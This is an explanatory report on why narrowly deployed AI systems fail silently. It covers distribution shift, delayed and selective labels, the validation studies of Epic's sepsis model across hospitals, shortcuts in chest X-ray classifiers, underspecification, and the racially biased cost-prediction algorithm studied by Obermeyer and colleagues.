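# Hidden failures of AI systems deployed in narrow, profitable uses

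## What a narrow deployment is and what makes a failure hidden

A narrow deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for one well-defined job. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who are getting worse, property companies use them to estimate house sale prices, and taxi services use them to drive cars within mapped parts of a city. Many of these systems earn or save money. Some fail when the place, people, scale or task changes, and the failure can go unnoticed for months.

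The developer builds the system, and the operator runs it in its own business or service; sometimes one company does both. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, describes a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on one of its language models for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the operator (Hoffmann's word is "deployer"), and the insurer's customers are the users. The deployment is narrow because the insurer uses the model only to answer its customers, even though the model can also write poems and computer code.

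### Operating conditions, and five ways of leaving them

A narrow deployment is bounded by its operating conditions, which are the places, people, inputs, tasks and time period for which the developer built and tested the system. Suppose a motor insurer sells policies in one region and receives 10,000 claims a month. A developer trains a model on three years of the insurer's past claims, nearly all from private car owners, to score how likely each new claim is to be fraudulent. In a typical month, 875 claims score above the insurer's cut-off and go to investigators, and the insurer pays the other 9,125 the same day. The operating conditions are one region, private motorists, recent years, about 10,000 claims a month and a single decision, whether to pay immediately or investigate.

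The insurer can take the model to a new place, such as a neighbouring region where hail is common and garages write their estimates differently. Perhaps one garage's letterhead marked dishonest claims in the original region. The letterhead is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the original data but not elsewhere. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, is a real example of a model used in a new place. Its accuracy fell short at a site outside its developer's tests. The insurer can also take on a new population without moving, for instance by insuring a delivery company whose vans are on the road ten hours a day.

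A system drifts out of its operating conditions over time, even if the operator changes nothing. Three years later, an ordinary bumper contains parking sensors and costs twice as much to replace, so the model scores legitimate bills as inflated.

Larger scale does damage by bringing more rare cases and by giving staff more to check. This insurer used to see a one-in-100,000 situation about once every ten months. At a million claims a month, it sees one about ten times a month. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, was in roughly this position in the recalls that followed its expansion. The insurer's investigators, who had 875 claims to examine, now have 87,500. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the difficulty of scaling up human checking as fast as operators add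 users and locations among the barriers to oversight.

Finally, the task can change. For example, a manager might notice that the fraud scores are already in the database and start using them to decide which customers may renew their policies, even though nobody tested the scores for that purpose.

In practice, several of these changes happen together, since a new region brings new people and more claims. None of them breaks the software. Rao and colleagues point out that developers mostly run pre-release tests in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, so good results on those tests don't establish that a system will work well after release.

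### What revenue measures

Operators usually extend a system to new conditions because it works in the current ones. Suppose that each same-day payment saves the invented insurer €15 in handling costs, or about €137,000 a month in total. That is a good reason to want the model in the next region too. But the figure measures only what the insurer gains, and it comes from the old conditions, so it is not evidence about the model's accuracy under the new ones.

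The model's two kinds of error affect the insurer's accounts differently. If the model misses a fraud, the insurer pays out money it did not owe and has a reason to look for the loss. If the model flags an honest claim, the claimant waits and pays for a hire car herself. If she gives up, the insurer keeps the money, and the mistake appears in its accounts as a saving. Hoffmann describes a real case with the same structure, in which Starbucks cut costs with shift-scheduling software while its staff lost predictable hours and incomes.

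Some harm to others comes back to the operator when customers leave, claimants sue or regulators impose fines. How much comes back depends on the law and on whether the people affected know what happened to them. Some participants at workshops that fed into the work of Rao and colleagues thought that too little does. They complained that makers and operators of AI face few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people, and that customers must first be persuaded to pay for monitoring. These are anonymous opinions, and they do not establish how common the problem is. Even so, an operator's revenue can rise while its system does more harm, if the harm falls on people whose losses do not appear in the operator's accounts.

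### What counts as a failure, and when it shows

Hoffmann defines an AI failure broadly, as any case where a system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output. She uses a separate term, "integration harm", for harm caused by systems that work as intended but that someone put in an unsuitable setting. This report uses "failure" for both. The claims model fails when it misjudges delivery vans, and its use also fails when honest customers lose their renewals because of accurate fraud scores. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment, which is a documented review of whom a system may affect, how it may fail and what the operator will do about it.

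*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. In the claims example, the fault is the lack of van claims in the training data, the error is a wrong score, and the failure is that an honest driver goes unpaid. The fault can remain harmless for years, until the first delivery company signs a contract. An operator can therefore learn little from a long clean record about how the system will perform in conditions it has not yet met.

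Failures also differ in how they become visible. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorts them by the time and manner of discovery:

- An immediate failure sets off an alert within minutes. The claims server crashes and all payments stop.
- A delayed failure comes to light within hours or days. A faulty update flags 60% of claims, and the investigators see their backlog grow.
- A silent failure triggers no alarm, and people learn of it only through an audit, a complaint or visible harm, often weeks or months later. The model scores the residents of one district slightly too high.

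Bajaj, an independent researcher who writes about language-model systems, classes 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, though her definitions are more useful than her statistics. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the servers behind language models, explains how a failure can be silent. Standard health checks record whether an answer arrived, so a wrong answer that arrives on time with the usual success code passes all of them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses "silent failure" slightly differently, to mean that an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. The invented insurer would have this kind of failure if complaints about slow payment piled up in a mailbox and nobody connected them with the model.

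### Outcome labels and missing measurements

To know whether a prediction was right, someone has to compare it with an outcome label, which is a record of what happened. The label might record whether a hospital patient had sepsis, whether a borrower repaid a loan, or whether a claim to the insurer was fraudulent. Labels often arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Some labels never arrive, and *STUDD* (2021) notes that an operator may get them for only some cases.

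This last problem is systematic for the insurer. It investigates the claims that the model flags and pays the others, so it gets labels only for the flagged claims. Labels that exist only for the cases that a system or its user acted on are called selective labels. Even these labels may be inaccurate, because "an investigator rejected the claim" is only a proxy target for fraud, meaning a measurable stand-in for it, and investigators make mistakes.

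Two silent failures at this insurer would need different remedies. Suppose the model treats one district unfairly. The insurer already holds the addresses, the decisions and the results of appeals, but nobody has compared them. Bajaj calls this incidental blindness, where a known measurement would have caught the failure but the operator had not set it up. Now suppose the model misses a new kind of fraud. The insurer pays those claims without an investigation, so no analysis of its existing records can separate them from honest ones. Bajaj calls this structural blindness. The insurer would need to create a new source of information, for instance by sending 100 randomly chosen low-scoring claims to the investigators every month.

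The line between the two depends on what information one counts as available. Bajaj's main example of the structural kind is a mistake in a widely used software library for training language models. The usual training curves looked normal, but a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. So a "structural" failure is one that can't be detected from the signals a system produces in operation, though someone with another source of information may still find it. Both remedies at the insurer are forms of post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system's behaviour or effects after it enters use.

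### Input shift and relationship shift

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data on which a developer built a system and the data the system meets in use. Write X for what the model sees about a case and Y for the outcome. The probability of any combination of the two is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

where P(X) describes the mix of cases and P(Y | X) the chance of each outcome given what the model sees. Either factor can change.

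In an input shift ("covariate shift" in the technical literature), the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used only on cartoons, where a cat is still a cat but looks different from the training photographs. Or suppose the claims model is wrong on 4% of car claims and 20% of van claims. Its overall error rate is 4.8% when vans are 5% of the mix and 10.4% when they are 40%, although its error rate for each kind of vehicle is the same in both cases. Even the 4.8% average hides the 20% error rate on van claims. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about medical models, where an average can mask a decline in performance for one group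 of patients.

In a relationship shift (also called "concept drift"), the same inputs come to imply different outcomes. Each month, the insurer receives about 200 windscreen claims from a certain group of garages, and 4 of the claims are fraudulent. Then some of the garages turn dishonest. The insurer still receives about 200 claims a month, and they look the same on paper, but 40 are now fraudulent. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that a model can itself cause such a shift, because decisions based on its predictions change the outcomes.

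An operator can spot an input shift from the inputs alone, by counting vans, but cannot spot a pure relationship shift that way. In a test on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, Solozobov altered the link between the loans' features and their outcomes but left the features alone. He tracked four indicators that need no labels: the spread of the scores, the spread of the inputs and two measures of the model's confidence. None of them moved, and none could have, because nothing they are calculated from had changed, so the test only demonstrates the definition. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the more general result behind it, that without some assumption about the kind of shift, nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new cases that lack labels.

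### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose that for one month the insurer investigates all 10,000 claims, so every claim has a label, and later does the same in the new region, where fraud is rarer.

| | Home region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Honest claims | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
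| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 14% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 400 of 500. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 9,025 of 9,500. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 400 of 875 at home and 80 of 575 in the new region.

The model still distinguishes fraudulent claims from honest ones as well as before, but there is less fraud to find, and false alarms rise slightly, from 475 to 495, because there are more honest claims. Dolin and colleagues call this a label shift, meaning that an outcome becomes more or less common while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. A label shift usually changes both the mix of inputs and how likely the outcome is for a given input. Here, a flag that used to mean an almost even chance of fraud now means about a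 one-in-seven chance.

The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.93, a random fraudulent claim scores higher than a random honest one 93% of the time. Because AUROC compares one fraudulent claim with one honest claim at a time, it does not depend on how rare fraud is. It would be the same in both columns of the table, and an insurer that watched only AUROC would not learn that six out of seven people under investigation in the new region had done nothing wrong.

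## Accuracy lost at new sites

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) cites a figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Treatment works best early, but early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals run software that reads patient records and warns staff. One such program is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems supplies with its electronic medical records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

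### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression that gives fixed weights to facts about the patient, such as age, laboratory results and medication orders, and turns the weighted sum into a risk score, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. Epic released it in 2018 and by 2021 had 170 customers for it, representing hundreds of hospitals.

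*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports what it describes as the first independent test of Epic's model, using 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. With the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the positive predictive value as 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

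Epic disputed the result. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

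The argument about thresholds applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. The 183 patients were among 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, so staff would have looked into 38 flags for each of these patients.

Hospitals could have found this earlier because they had the scores, the treatments and the diagnoses. But nothing alerted them to a missed case, since a doctor who recognised sepsis unaided had no reason to check how the software had scored the patient. This blindness was incidental, in Bajaj's terms.

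### Why the two sets of figures differed

The move to a new hospital is not the only possible reason for the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. The Michigan researchers also used a different outcome label and excluded scores that the model had produced after a doctor had already acted.

Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. A billing code is a proxy for the disease, just as medical costs are a proxy for how ill a patient is. Michigan's label was closer to the definitions used by the CDC and Medicare, the public insurer. Diagnosis codes also counted, but only alongside measured signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he did not say Epic's analysis was wrong.

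The choice of sepsis definition can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of Epic's later version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and checked the same scores against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's, a spread of 0.09. The gap at Michigan was between 0.13 and 0.20, so the choice of definition could account for a good part of it, though nobody has shown that version 1 is equally sensitive to that choice.

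Epic has responded to criticism of its sepsis definition by saying that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Sepsis-3 is an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in a score for organ failure. It appeared in 2016, and the model's training data ended in 2015. But Epic released the model two years after Sepsis-3 appeared, and a health system in Houston switched it on as late as December 2022. Epic's reply also doesn't answer the objection to billing codes, because the Michigan researchers hadn't used Sepsis-3 either.

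The evidence suggests that antibiotic orders, which version 1 used as an input, are a more serious problem than billing codes. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the score rises once a doctor is already suspicious. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The input and the label therefore partly record the same event, and the model can do better on a test against that label by reflecting what the doctor has just decided.

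A later Michigan study measured the effect by excluding data recorded after certain points in a patient's care. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the model's accuracy as 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) calls the second figure "no better than a coin toss".

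*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in the timing of the alerts at two county emergency departments in Houston. The study covered 145,885 visits in 2023, and the model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. In 2,253 of those visits, the patient had sepsis at some point in the hospital stay, a positive predictive value of 31%. But only 550 developed it within six hours after the alert, the window that Epic recommends. Counting only those cases, the positive predictive value was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes. The alert was in use during the study, so it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that defined a case. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, differed from those on whom Epic built the model,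 but they did not test whether this affected the results.

Even with these explanations, the site itself affects accuracy. In a study described below, researchers ran version 1 at four health systems with the same label and method, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

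A weak score can still do some good. Epic told Becker's that several organisations had published benefits from the same model in other workflows. One of them, MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. The two results are compatible because the Michigan researchers measured the score alone, while the trial measured the warning together with the staff's response in one emergency department. Other hospitals therefore cannot assume that installing the software will bring the same benefit.

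### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 label and let hospitals retrain it on their own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

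*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large published test of version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. Each had tuned the model on its own records before switching it on. To compare the four tuned models, the researchers found the threshold at which each caught 60% of sepsis cases.

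| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases left out for want of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. Epic's own tests had put version 2's AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86, and this time the results supported the developer's figures. The antibiotic problem was also smaller. When the researchers counted sepsis as starting at the first sign that a clinician suspected it, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before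 the first blood culture or antibiotic order. The AUROC did drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another common response to suspected sepsis.

The last row of the table concerns incomplete records. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of Michigan's cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. This is a little unfair to the model, since no system can give much warning to a patient who arrives already septic. Still, part of the difference between the two figures comes from how quickly each hospital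 takes and processes blood.

The range of AUROC, from 0.82 to 0.92, has more than one possible cause. Wong and colleagues point out that Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department, and that sepsis already present on arrival is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. AUROC also rises when the patients without sepsis are easy to tell apart from those with it. The median encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and nearly a day at Michigan, and a patient who goes home after an afternoon with a sprained wrist is easy to tell apart from a septic one. At Mass General Brigham, the same model with the same label had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. MetroHealth's 0.92 may therefore be due as much to its short visits as to the model.

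### Why one threshold cannot serve every hospital

Positive predictive value follows from three numbers: the share of patients with sepsis (p), the sensitivity (Se) and the specificity (Sp). Out of all patients, a share p × Se have sepsis and get a flag, and a share (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) get a flag without having sepsis. Bayes' rule gives the chance of sepsis after a flag as the true flags divided by all flags:

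PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)).

With the figures from the table,

Michigan: (0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

MetroHealth: (0.018 × 0.60) / (0.018 × 0.60 + 0.982 × 0.04) = 0.0108 / 0.0501 = 0.22.

Per thousand patients, Michigan's staff get about 188 flags, of which 25 are true cases, and MetroHealth's get about 50, of which 11 are. The MetroHealth counts give a proportion of 0.22, while the published value is 0.20. Rounding explains the difference, since a specificity of 0.956 would appear as 0.96 in the table and gives 0.20.

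The invented insurer's flags were less often correct in a region with less fraud. Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a flag is more likely to be correct at MetroHealth because it has fewer false alarms. Only 4% of patients without sepsis are flagged there, compared with 17% at Michigan. If the two sites swapped specificities, the positive predictive value would be 6% at MetroHealth and 39% at Michigan. Predicting how often an alert will be correct at a new site therefore requires measuring the specificity there as well as how common the disease is.

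If Epic told all four health systems to raise an alert at 37, the score that catches 60% of cases at Emory, Michigan would catch fewer than 60%, because it has to go down to 14 to catch that many. If all four used 14 instead, Emory would catch more than 60% of its cases, but its staff would get more false alarms. Separate thresholds equalise the sensitivity, but a flagged patient still has a 13% chance of sepsis in Michigan and a 26% chance in Oregon. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each site also tuned its own copy, so a 30 at Emory and a 30 at Michigan come from two somewhat different models.

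Epic was right in 2021 that every hospital must set its own threshold. To do that, a hospital needs outcome labels for its own patients, which amounts to the local test that health systems commonly skip, as Wong and colleagues note.

All of these figures are calculated per patient. Nurses and doctors deal with individual alerts, and a model that scores everyone every 15 minutes can flag the same patient many times. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both per-patient and per-prediction results for version 2 at three hospitals around Boston, without local tuning and at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. Per prediction, with eight hours allowed for sepsis to appear, the AUROC was 0.62 and the positive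 predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

The patient-level method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays were shorter than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms led to later true ones being muted.

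The drop to 0.62 is larger than others have found. In the four-system study, the AUROC per prediction was between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Those sites had tuned the model. Their researchers also pooled predictions from the whole stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Nobody has run both methods on a tuned and an untuned copy at the same hospital, so it is unclear how much of the difference local tuning explains.

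Sepsis-3 also has a weakness as a label. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, version 2's median warning came 1.9 hours before onset. Eight cases are few, but they suggest that a model can warn clinicians before the Sepsis-3 onset and still be later than they would have started treatment.

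### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Research on medical images had shown before the Michigan study that a model can do well in its developer's tests for reasons that don't apply at other hospitals. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

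About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. The two sources also differed in small visual details, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time, so a network trained to detect pneumonia could use the hospital as a shortcut. Mount Sinai supplied about 42,000 images and the NIH about 112,000, which means that about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, a model that always picked the Mount Sinai image as the one with pneumonia would be right 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases, both images would come from the same source and the model would have to pick at random. Knowing only the hospital would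 therefore give an AUROC of about 0.86. This shortcut doesn't help at Indiana, where every image comes from the same place.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts Over Signal*, examined networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers had built training sets by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. Networks trained this way had an AUROC above 0.99 on images from the original collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. When DeGrave and colleagues traced which parts of an image had raised the score, they often found text markers and the edges of the picture.

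The antibiotic order in version 1 of Epic's model resembles these cues, except that it has a medical connection with the disease, which a metal marker does not have with pneumonia. An antibiotic order will predict sepsis at almost any hospital once a doctor has acted. It fails in the hours before the doctor acts, which is the period the hospital installed the model to cover.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

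A developer who finds a shortcut can remove it, but a model may also fail at a new site without any identifiable shortcut, because the training data did not determine how it should behave there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's test data but behave differently elsewhere.

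One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

I(t) ≈ I(0) × e^((β − γ)t),

so early case counts reveal the difference β − γ and very little else. Suppose the difference is 0.2 per day. The pair β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 fits the early data, and so does β = 0.5, γ = 0.3. The height of the peak, however, depends on the ratio R = β/γ. The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, which is 30% for the first pair and 9% for the second. Nobody could choose between them by checking their fit to the first weeks, however many cases the data contained.

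Neural networks have millions of quantities that the training data don't determine, and the random numbers that start the training settle many of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The networks were almost equally accurate on the types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on a type that the data had left out. The researchers found similar results for skin conditions, everyday photographs and predictions from medical records.

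A hospital may accept a model because of its score on the developer's test data, but many similar models with the same score might have done better or worse on that hospital's patients, and the test data cannot show which. D'Amour and colleagues recommend extra tests on conditions that the training data did not cover, such as a new camera. These tests help only with the differences that somebody thought to include.

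### A US model in Berlin

Newer tests still find the problem seen in the early X-ray networks. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) reports on neural networks that were trained on a large US intensive-care database and then applied, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. These were research models that no hospital had put into use. They predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within the next six hours. Their AUROC was 0.84 on held-out US patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

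The difference would have meant more false alarms on a ward. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the hours that preceded sepsis, each patient without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in the US data and 0.55 in Berlin, or roughly one every two hours.

Part of the drop comes from how accuracy was measured. Patients without sepsis are easiest to recognise just before they leave, when they are well. Matching them to septic patients by time since admission gives those last hours less weight. This lowers the US figure by 0.06 but barely changes the Berlin figure, so the loss from the transfer shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11. The labels also differed. The Berlin records lacked laboratory cultures, so Lichtner had to infer a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

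The networks may also have relied on site-specific cues. Their inputs included whether the hospital had taken each measurement. This helps prediction because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, but it reflects the habits of one hospital. As a check, Lichtner tested how well the networks predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, when there should be few signs of it. In Berlin the AUROC fell towards 0.5, as expected. In the US data it stayed well above that, which suggests that the networks had picked up general signs of poor health or patterns peculiar to the American hospital. A plain logistic regression did worse than the networks on the US patients but matched or beat them in Berlin at some time horizons.

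The drop in Berlin was unusually large. In earlier work with models from the same database, the AUROC fell by 0.07 and 0.09 at two other European sites and by 0.10 at a different set of US hospitals. Crossing a border therefore seems to matter less than one might think, since moving a model within one country can reduce its AUROC as much as moving it across the Atlantic.

### A transfer that held up

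Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina developed their own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, for their emergency departments. In *Evaluating Sepsis Watch Generalizability Through Multisite External Validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on about 205,000 past visits to four emergency sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 and varied little between sites. Wong and colleagues, who tested version 2 of Epic's model, list Sepsis Watch among the models whose published results are generally better than Epic's.

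So a sepsis model can keep its accuracy when it moves from a university hospital to community hospitals in another state. But sepsis was rare at Summa, so the model raised many false alarms for each true case despite its high AUROC. Part of that high AUROC may also come from the mix of patients, as at MetroHealth, because Valan and colleagues looked at emergency visits, most of which are easy to tell apart from sepsis.

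## Accurate prediction of the wrong target

A model can stay accurate at every new site and still fail if it predicts something other than what its users need to know. This happens when the real goal is hard to measure. Hospital databases do not record how much extra care a patient needs, for example, and chatbot logs do not show whether the advice was good. Developers therefore choose a proxy target, such as a patient's medical costs or a user's rating, much as Epic used billing codes to stand for sepsis.

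Sometimes the proxy already understates certain people's needs in the data, so a model that predicts it accurately will underrate those needs too. The gap between the proxy and the goal can also grow during training, because a system trained to raise the proxy may do so in ways that don't advance the goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

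### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, using 2013–2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

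A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome Y, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, white].

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

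Both results hold because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system. A Black patient will therefore tend to be sicker than a white patient with the same predicted costs, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not change that.

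The researchers estimated the effect on who was offered extra care with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5% indicates the size of the gap, not what better software would achieve.

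A more realistic test was to train three new models in the same way, each on a different label. "Avoidable" costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
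| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected this way also accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending, so a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would have reason to keep the cost label. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing medical crises.

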